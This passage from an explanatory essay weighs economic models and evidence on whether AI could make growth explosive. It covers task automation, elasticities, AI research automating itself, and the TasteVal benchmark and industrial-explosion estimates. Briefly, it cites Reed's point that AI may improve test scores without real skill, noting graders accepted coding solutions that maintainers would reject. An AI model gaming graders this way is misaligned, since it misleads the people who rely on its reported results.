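In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to estimate the pace from American history. They use official figures on output, labour and capital for private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, and for farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software over shorter periods.

No official series shows how many tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in various years. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers still received 58% of income in 2023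 for doing the last 19% of tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were weak links.

Jones and Tonetti also need an assumption about which tasks firms automate first. They assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the human tasks that remain. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had millions of years to make people good at walking and seeing, but did not select them for solving complex mathematical problems. Machines therefore tend to take over first in tasks where people are slow and so expensive.

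Jones and Tonetti use these inputs to work out how much automation has contributed to the growth of labour productivity. When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, so automating 1.7% of human tasks a year raises labour productivity by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. In their data it rose by 2.3% a year, which leaves about −0.1% a year for everything else, including people getting better at the tasks they still do. They find this plausible because they doubt that a graduate today is much better at writing essays without a computer than a graduate was in 1950.

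Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. A firm will replace a worker as soon as a machine costs the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

To see how much automating new tasks mattered, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms stopped doing so after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing, whereas it actually rose to 42%. Improvements in machines would have mattered less and less, and at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would not have happened. They concede that the calculation ignores the other things researchers would presumably have worked on if automation had been impossible.

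The least reliable input is ChatGPT's estimate of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti in January called the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half as high, machines would only need to have improved 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the calculation would no longer show that stopping automation in 1950 would have reduced growth much. They plan to repeat the estimate many times to get margins of error, but repeating it would only show how much ChatGPT's answers vary, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

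### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Some output pays for new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in production and research, so output rises and pays for more ideas.

They run the model with two rates of improvement. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

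In the second, machines in every industry improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As in the other hyperbolic models, some limit missing from the equations would have to stop this first. The simulation starts the break with the past in 2020, but growth has since averaged far below 4.2%. If the break came in 2030 instead, incomes would become infinite around 2070.

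Both simulations have three variants. In one, people keep 3% of tasks forever. In another, machines eventually do everything. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate, because Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their work by only 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, though, the three variants look almost the same for 75 years. Economic data might therefore contain no evidence until late this century of whether machines will ever take over the last tasks.

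The results have changed a good deal as Jones and Tonetti have revised the paper, which they describe as preliminary.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with constant growth | +19% | +13% |
| Strength of the feedback (growth explodes above 1) | 1.40 | 0.95 |
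| Long-run growth if human tasks dwindle but never vanish | Explodes | Rises towards 19% a year |

The last three rows are for the simulation in which AI continues past patterns. A loss of 134% would mean productivity had fallen since 1950. According to Balsinde in *Past Automation and Future*, they estimated at a talk in February that automation contributed around half of past growth. In Jones's slides from May, the slower simulation had barely changed, but growth in the faster one reached 13% by 2040, up from the figure of just under 10% projected in March.

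The forecast for the next few decades has been fairly stable, provided that AI continues past patterns. The long-run forecast has not. The feedback number in the table is roughly

(0.5 + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) ÷ 3,

where *x* is the percentage of human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage by which people improve, and 3 is the growth of total output in percent. With *x* at 1.7, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 1.3 and an elasticity of 0.3 gives just under 1, close to the exact values. Lowering the elasticity was therefore enough to turn an eventual explosion into steady growth. Even the steady rate is fragile. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 19% a year when the feedback is 0.95, but only 9% when it is 0.90.

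### How low the elasticity is

Economists can't easily observe substitution between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. This elasticity averages 0.3 in a review of many studies and is between 0.4 and 0.7 in two more recent papers. When machines get cheaper, firms can respond by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are, so these estimates should be upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. An elasticity of 0.3 is a reasonable choice, but 0.5 would also be consistent with the recent estimates.

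The share of income that goes to computers also suggests a low elasticity. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably spend a growing share of their money on it. The rise during the boom is some evidence for a higher elasticity, since firms were then finding many new uses for computers. The figures also predate most of the spending on AI data centres.

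The next table shows how much depends on this number. Like Jones and Tonetti's examples, it assumes that office and other cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and that nobody who loses such work does any other work.

| Elasticity | Software becomes free (2% of spending) | All cognitive work becomes free (a third) | 99% of spending becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% | 4.6 times today's output |
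| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 7.2 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 100 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times today's output | A million times |

The elasticity hardly matters for software, but it matters a lot for cognitive work. Automating cognitive work over ten years would add about 1.8% a year to growth with an elasticity of 0.3 and about 4.1% with 0.5. For near-total automation, the results vary so much with the elasticity that historical estimates of it are little help. Those estimates come from changes in wages and machine prices that were small compared with making most work free, and nobody knows whether the elasticity would stay the same.

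The assumption about displaced workers matters just as much. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by 78% instead of 19% if everyone who lost cognitive work moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there. Spread over ten years, that would add 6% a year to growth. Many displaced workers, such as accountants who became electricians, would be worse at the new work, at least at first, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between. The calculations in which unlimited AI does surprisingly little get that result partly by assuming that a large part of the workforce sits idle.

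Jones compares the economy to a chain of 20 links and says that making 17 of them infinitely strong can have modest effects. If each link stands for tasks that cost the same, the tasks that made up 85% of spending become free. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would more than double even if no workers moved from those tasks to the remaining ones, and would rise 15-fold if they all did. Those effects would be modest only if they took a very long time to arrive.

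### Whether AI would break the pattern

Coey, writing about the January version, argues that nothing about the model is particular to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas in practice inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. Inventors would have a strong incentive to do so. If the tasks that once accounted for 90% of spending had become free, doubling productivity in the remaining tasks would double total output, while doubling it anywhere else would add nothing.

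But businesses have always had reasons to automate expensive work, and the pace of automation since 1950 already reflects those efforts. Hard tasks can take a long time to automate even when the rewards are large. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading after more than 20 years of work. This history is a weaker guide if AI makes the search for solutions much cheaper, because no earlier machine could do that across so many fields.

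This is close to another of Coey's objections, that relationships estimated from past decades may not hold once AI arrives. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments. The model is sensitive to such changes. Jones and Tonetti assume that once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. If AI reduced that to 5.7 times, the feedback in their slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to 1.14, and growth would eventually explode. Coey also objects that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

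Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mix of both. The faster one partly answers Coey, since it makes the whole economy behave like its most rapidly automating industry. But even the computer industry has always relied on human engineers, managers and technicians, so its record of very fast improvement in machines doesn't show what would happen if machines could learn almost any job.

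Coey would therefore add digital workers to the model as a new input that grows through investment. This change is smaller than it may seem, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace a worker completely at any task where they are cheap enough, and investment already adds more of them. Digital workers would remove the bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that other machines can't, so if they could do only office work, plumbers and nurses would still be scarce.

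Coey also suggests that AI could help people do even those tasks. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but an electrician, for example, might use AI to find a fault in half the time. If AI made people 20% more productive at every remaining task, output would rise by up to 20% without AI replacing anyone. Coey gives no numbers for any of these proposals and accepts that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

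The weak-link argument would fail most directly if machines soon took over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti list some that they expect people to keep for at least several decades: calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. If general-purpose robots could do such work by about 2030, people would no longer be the scarce input, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would stop mattering. Energy or materials might then become the bottleneck.

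AI's recent successes in mathematics are weak evidence that it will become able to do the physical tasks that could hold back the rest of the economy. Moravec's paradox suggests that machines will prove theorems long before they can rewire a house. Faster progress in robotics would be much better evidence.

Some tasks on the list would not hold back the whole economy. The formula treats every task as necessary for all output. Data centres do need electricians, but steel mills don't need footballers, even though people may prefer to watch other people play football. If machines could do everything required to build more machines, that part of the economy might grow explosively even if people still ran every kindergarten. How much total GDP rose would then depend on what people spent their money on.

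Growth could also become explosive before machines had taken over every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if workers switch tasks and investment keeps up, automation adds roughly *x*/(1 − *σ*) to the growth rate, where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require firms to automate about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year. That is ten times the average pace since 1950 and four times the pace in the computer industry. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms would still have to automate about 12% a year.

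## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up the rest of the economy

Many people who expect automation to speed up tenfold think AI will make this possible by taking over the research that improves AI, in what they call an intelligence explosion.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) breaks the loop into two steps. As AI gets better and faster at research, a company in effect gains more researchers, and those researchers then produce better AI. Engineers have long relied on a similar loop, using computers to design better computer chips. Chips have improved very quickly but at a fairly steady pace, so a loop alone doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

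### How research effort becomes knowledge

Economists describe this process with an idea production function, a formula for how fast knowledge grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard version:

yearly growth of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*.

Here *A* is existing knowledge, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates.

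Ideas get harder to find because people can discover each one only once and tend to discover the easy ones first. AI developers, for example, have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, their estimate of *β* is about 3.1 if *λ* is 1. Each doubling of productivity then takes 8.6 times (2 to the power 3.1) as much research as the one before.

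With a *β* that high, automating research would not be enough for explosive growth. Even if every doubling of productivity also doubled research effort, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI software being much easier to improve than productivity in the economy as a whole.

### When progress accelerates

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. The first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third just under 7, and the fourth about 5. As in other hyperbolic models, software quality in these equations becomes infinite after a finite time, in this case four years.

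If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the second doubling would take 18 months, the third 27 and the fourth 40. Progress would slow, but software would still be more than six times as good after four years. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that self-improvement could bring important gains in capability without becoming explosive.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of quality takes less than twice as much research as the last. In the formula, this happens when *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio, often called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It is 1.7 in the first example and 0.6 in the second. For productivity in the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32.

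Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers can estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All three are well above the figure for the whole economy, but the chess estimate is below 1. The estimates come from years when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. If some of the progress required those extra chips, the estimates are too high for a company that could not add any.

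### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

AI could also improve chips, and the economy could build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which advances in one field raise the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

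Feedback loops that are each too weak to keep progress accelerating can do so together. As a simplified example, suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and each doubling of research leads to 0.8 doublings of software quality and 0.3 doublings of chip performance. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of research AI can do, so each doubling of research leads to another 1.1 doublings, and progress accelerates. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the condition for acceleration in terms of money, saying that a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

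Davidson and colleagues base a simple simulation on recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and other sectors see 5% automation, the equations reach a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Full automation of software research is a more demanding requirement than the modest 5% elsewhere, and Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research.

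Korinek is an author of both this paper and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, in which AI's effect on research adds very little by 2030. The results differ because the models make different assumptions. In the Anthropic model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so 32% more output pays for only 32% more research. All research adds to a single stock of ideas, with a *β* of nearly 3, so that much extra research would make the stock about 10% larger, but only over decades. In the network model, automated software research improves the AI that does the research, so research effort can grow much faster than GDP.

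The Anthropic model also takes AI's future abilities as given, so new ideas cannot lead to better AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Their result is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it does show that faster research would add little to output within a few years if ideas took as long as usual to raise it.

### Whether experiments would hold AI research back

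AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, which can occupy many chips for a long time. If AI gave a company a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for results. Tadepalli reports that estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power range from not at all to easily.

Choosing better experiments is one way around a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI does this on eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist attacks. The AI under test proposes an experiment, a second AI writes the code and runs it, and the first AI interprets the result and chooses the next experiment. It can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared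 each AI with the best human attempt at each problem.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.4. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert did in 40. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human's. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

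By this measure, AI could relieve a shortage of chips quite quickly. But while AI reaches the experts' results much sooner than it used to, the quality of its final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. If progress at the leading companies depends on results that people could not have reached at all, the slower trend in quality may matter more.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the AI systems' final entries and about 1,600 other experiments, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in the experts' entries either, so the problems may have been too small to require invention. The best human researchers were better than the AI systems at telling real improvements from chance, because they measured how much results varied from run to run.

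The test is also easier than much real AI research, since the AI gets a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. The test does not cover running experiments on thousands of chips or deciding which problems are worth solving.

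Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are very sensitive to this evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the model's estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would set off an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it carries over to research at the leading companies, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments.

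### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that most models of an intelligence explosion combine. AI becomes more capable when it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient when it does more of the same work with the same computing power. These models assume that enough poor researchers can replace an excellent one. But it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

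In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to learn new tasks and to run on less computing power. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks that people still had to do would limit the pace of research. If it only learned new tasks, the same chips would have to be spread across more of them.

The central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, just above it. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and existing measurements of that rate disagree widely. The next table divides each measurement by the growth in research staff, which has been about 2.4-fold a year.

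| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on science questions, apart from cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 9% | 0.10 |

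The team that produced the last estimate retrained older models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the improvement from 2012 to 2023 came from changes whose benefits grew with the size of the training run. A company that had to improve AI on a fixed number of chips might not be able to count on such gains. Without them, explosive AI progress from software alone would be very unlikely.

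Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for their experiments. A company would have to divide its chips between the two uses, so 49% may be too high. But the model also doesn't fully capture AI that judges research better than any person, which is closer to what TasteVal measures, and that could make 49% too low.

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's help to researchers increases with its capability at only about 60% of the rate needed for progress to accelerate on its own. That estimate leaves out gains from better-chosen experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn add them, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range, provided that AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain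 itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

### From better AI to higher output

Even a successful explosion in AI research would add little to world output until the resulting AI did useful work elsewhere. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a company first automates programming and then the rest of AI research. Because of bottlenecks, a huge workforce of superhuman AI programmers speeds up the company's algorithmic progress only about fourfold, but that is enough to produce AI that is better at research too. The resulting superintelligence later helps build robots and factories, so most of the economic change comes after the explosion.

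In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) quotes a prediction that within a year of automating coding, AI would be "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". Reed doubts this because AI gets good at things it can practise. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their actual work, but for most jobs there are only descriptions and advice. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre might keep scoring better on tests without learning to run a company. Even in programming, on one well-known test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

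If Reed is right, AI companies would have to put their systems to work across the economy before those systems could master most jobs, so slow adoption would delay AI's abilities as well as its benefits. Reed admits that the argument is partly a guess. Companies could shorten the delay by buying data or paying experts to create it, but they could not avoid it entirely if useful data came only from watching how customers and competitors responded.

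In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are more optimistic about the speed of invention. They think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, because AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

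Even if AI produced a century's worth of inventions in ten years, economic growth would not necessarily be explosive. At 2% a year, income per person rises about sevenfold in a century. The same rise in a decade would require growth of 22% a year. But if firms took 40 years to put the inventions to use, as they did with electric power in factories, growth would average about 5% a year.

Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argue that people put too much weight on research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* summarises their evidence that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of labour productivity growth. If productivity grows by 2% a year, research contributes 0.4 points of that. Making research ten times as productive would then raise growth to only 5.6%, even if the gains came immediately. However,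 the 20% figure may understate the importance of research, because much new equipment has to be invented before firms can buy it, and growth statistics credit that part of the gain to the equipment.

Their other argument is about which jobs AI will be able to do first. Erdil and Barnett write that most of a researcher's work requires more than pure reasoning, including acting independently, handling images and other kinds of information, and keeping track of a long project. AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, and those jobs are worth far more to the economy than research. In a comment on the essay, one of them nonetheless expects AI to eventually match or surpass people in virtually every field.

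People who expect an intelligence explosion first can reply that AI companies are trying hardest to automate their own research. They can test new software quickly, without waiting for customers to reorganise or regulators to approve anything. AI might therefore take over AI research years before it takes over accounting, even if the two jobs require similar abilities. TasteVal gives this reply some support, since AI now outperforms experts at choosing small experiments while people still do most other work. But choosing experiments is only part of research, and companies have not yet automated the whole job.

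Most of the extra output could come from AI doing ordinary jobs, as Erdil and Barnett expect, even if AI research determines how soon AI is good enough to do them. The two sides would still disagree about timing. If AI research is automated long before other work, AI's abilities could jump suddenly across the economy. If research and other work are automated together, investors and governments would see broad automation coming.

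The size of the effect also depends on whether better AI can do physical work. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and the elasticity of substitution between it and other work is 0.5, unlimited AI that could do all cognitive work would raise output by 125%, provided that displaced workers all moved into the remaining work and did it equally well. That would add about 18 percentage points a year to growth if adoption took five years, but only 2.7 points if it took 30. The boost would end once AI had taken over the cognitive work, unless machines could do more of the remaining work.

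Explosive growth may not require an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu think such an explosion is implausible, according to *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Metacast's description of a 2025 interview. They still expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, though they do not expect AI that can replace people generally until 2045 or later.

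## What superhuman intelligence can achieve without experiments, machines and energy

An AI that could improve itself would still have to find out facts about the world and get things built. Mathematics requires neither, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a good test of what reasoning alone can do. AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, according to Noahpinion, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date, and one week before it, forecasters expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi.

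### Opposite lessons from the same proof

According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang concluded that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. Wang wrote that the remaining constraints are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He thinks AI will probably become the largest contributor to progress in nearly every field.

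Sceptics can accept Wang's list and draw the opposite conclusion. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit. Claude could build on 150 years of published mathematics, and a computer could check all 17 million lines of the result. Developing a better battery also requires facts that nobody has recorded yet, and someone has to make and test batteries to get them. The proof is no evidence about how long such work takes, so closing Wang's three gaps could take a few years or many decades.

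According to thezvi, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But while a programmer can test code in seconds, testing whether a drug prevents dementia takes years.

Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof and compared it to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express. A lack of understanding matters less outside mathematics. An engineer can use a stronger alloy without knowing why it is strong, but someone still has to make the alloy and test it.

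### Whether intelligence has diminishing returns

Before the Riemann proof, Smith asked in Noahpinion why such capable AI had changed daily life so little. One answer he considers comes from François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI's abilities. Chollet thinks intelligence has a maximum because it is a conversion ratio, like an engine's efficiency. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. He thinks the cleverest people haven't quite reached the maximum, but that beyond some point further gains would be marginal.

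Smith gives two reasons why this might be true. First, data contain only so much information, however clever the person or machine that studies them. Second, in chaotic systems, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Even perfect reasoning would not extend the forecast without better measurements, and measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend it by only 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

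Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in many tasks that matter. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

It was clearly possible to be much better at mathematics than the best humans, and Tao's guess of 2050 suggests that even experts are poor at judging where AI will stall. But success in mathematics is only weak evidence about elections, because an election depends partly on chance, while a theorem is either true or false.

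Even if there is a limit to how accurate forecasts can be, AI could still make them more useful. A trader who wins 55% of even-money bets instead of 50% makes a profit of 10 stakes per 100 bets instead of breaking even. A good team of forecasters can answer perhaps a few hundred questions a year, while AI could answer millions, including ones that nobody would have paid a team to look at. Similarly, an AI no more persuasive than a good salesperson could hold a million conversations at once and adapt each one to the listener.

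### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word "superintelligence" because people who use it tend to confuse a system's capabilities with its power. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge, tools and organisations.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but superhuman AI is still a coherent idea. "AI that does better than the best people at every task" describes it clearly enough, even if no single scale of intelligence exists. Capability can also bring power. Firms give more work and money to whoever does the job best, and a sufficiently good hacker can gain access that nobody granted. The distinction matters most for economic growth in the physical world, where an AI that designed a perfect factory would still need someone to build it.

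### What many fast copies could add

Smith's main reply to Chollet is that AI could transform the economy without being much wiser than a person, because firms can run as many copies as they have chips for. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could think much faster than people and become expert in many fields at once. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking to choose the best ones. AI could also reanalyze old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

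MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much a shortage of equipment would matter. They assume that the speed of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75, so progress ten times as fast takes about 22 times as much effort. They also suppose that thinking makes up 70% of research, and that the other 30%, laboratories and other physical inputs, doesn't grow. Progress ten times as fast would then take about 80 times as much thinking. They expect AI to increase thinking by a factor of billions, so the shortage of equipment hardly changes their conclusion.

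However, their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and the speed of progress about 2.5-fold. Research could then go ten times faster only if people or robots also built more laboratories. AI's success in TasteVal is modest evidence that better planning can make up for scarce equipment, but TasteVal used small software experiments, which are easy to repeat.

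Smith has two further replies, and both depend on AI's ability to handle large amounts of data. The first uses the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for ASML's chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, could write down how to make these mirrors, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread among many employees. He says AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors and suggest small improvements for the factory to try.

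His second suggestion is that some parts of nature follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for AI to use. Language seems to be an example. Linguists never found simple laws that would let a computer talk like a person, but AI learned to do it from examples. Turbulence or the behaviour of plasma might be similar. Nobody knows how many such patterns exist. AI would need measurements to find them, but sensors on a working production line are much cheaper than a new laboratory.

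### Factories that build factories

If machines are the scarce input, AI might help to make more of them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. At first, AI tells human workers what to build and how, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories produce the parts for more robots and factories. In the last stage, tiny machines reproduce themselves within days or weeks.

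MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar sequence, with a fairly gradual start because people would have to build the first capable robots. They think the cost would be manageable. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number produced. If robot prices fell at the same rate, a hundred-thousandfold increase in the total number produced would cut them by 97.5%.

The most detailed estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could grow comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore bought by aluminium smelters. He combines these with tables of each industry's buildings and equipment. He estimates that if robots did all the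 work and nobody consumed anything, the industries could reproduce themselves in about a year, with no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

That is much faster than the limit of 28% a year for an economy that saves everything but whose capital produces output worth only a third of its value each year. The difference comes mainly from what the economy makes. Much of today's capital is in houses, shops and hospitals, which don't produce more capital. Binder's economy would concentrate on machinery, metals and construction.

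| What doubles | Doubling time | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| Automated factories | 2.5 years | Factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them work on new factories |
| Robots that reinvest their earnings | Under 6 months | A $100,000 robot works five times a person's hours and earns $225,000 a year after costs |
| A fully automated economy | About 1 year | Input-output tables, with all output reinvested |
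| The same economy with half its output reinvested | 20 months | As above |
| Fruit flies | Under a week | Growth in ideal conditions |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | Under 2 days | Growth in ideal conditions |

The robot estimate is the least convincing of the industrial ones. It assumes that robots would keep earning what human workers earn now, although adding so many robots would push wages down. It also leaves out the factories the robots would work in. The estimate for factories is more modest but still implies growth of 32% a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder argues that redesigning production could shorten his own figure to between four and eight months.

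MacAskill and Moorhouse cite living things to show that complicated objects can copy themselves very quickly. These examples are good evidence that physics allows such fast copying, but poor evidence that engineers could soon achieve it. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas factories have to start from ore. Evolution also took billions of years to produce flies, and nobody can yet design anything like one. Such growth also can't last long, since a gram of duckweed that doubled every two days would weigh a billion tonnes after 100 days.

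Binder's figure describes an economy already rebuilt for rapid growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he starts from today's economy, which has few robots and makes too little machinery. From there, energy supply takes about four years to double, because power plants are expensive and everything else also needs the power they produce. The next doubling takes about two years. Binder measures physical output, and GDP could grow more slowly if machine-made goods became very cheap.

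In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these results. The person who reposted the interview commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had done very little to show how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes AI and robots can already do all the work, and much of the disagreement is about whether and when they will be able to.

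### How many robots there are, and what they can do

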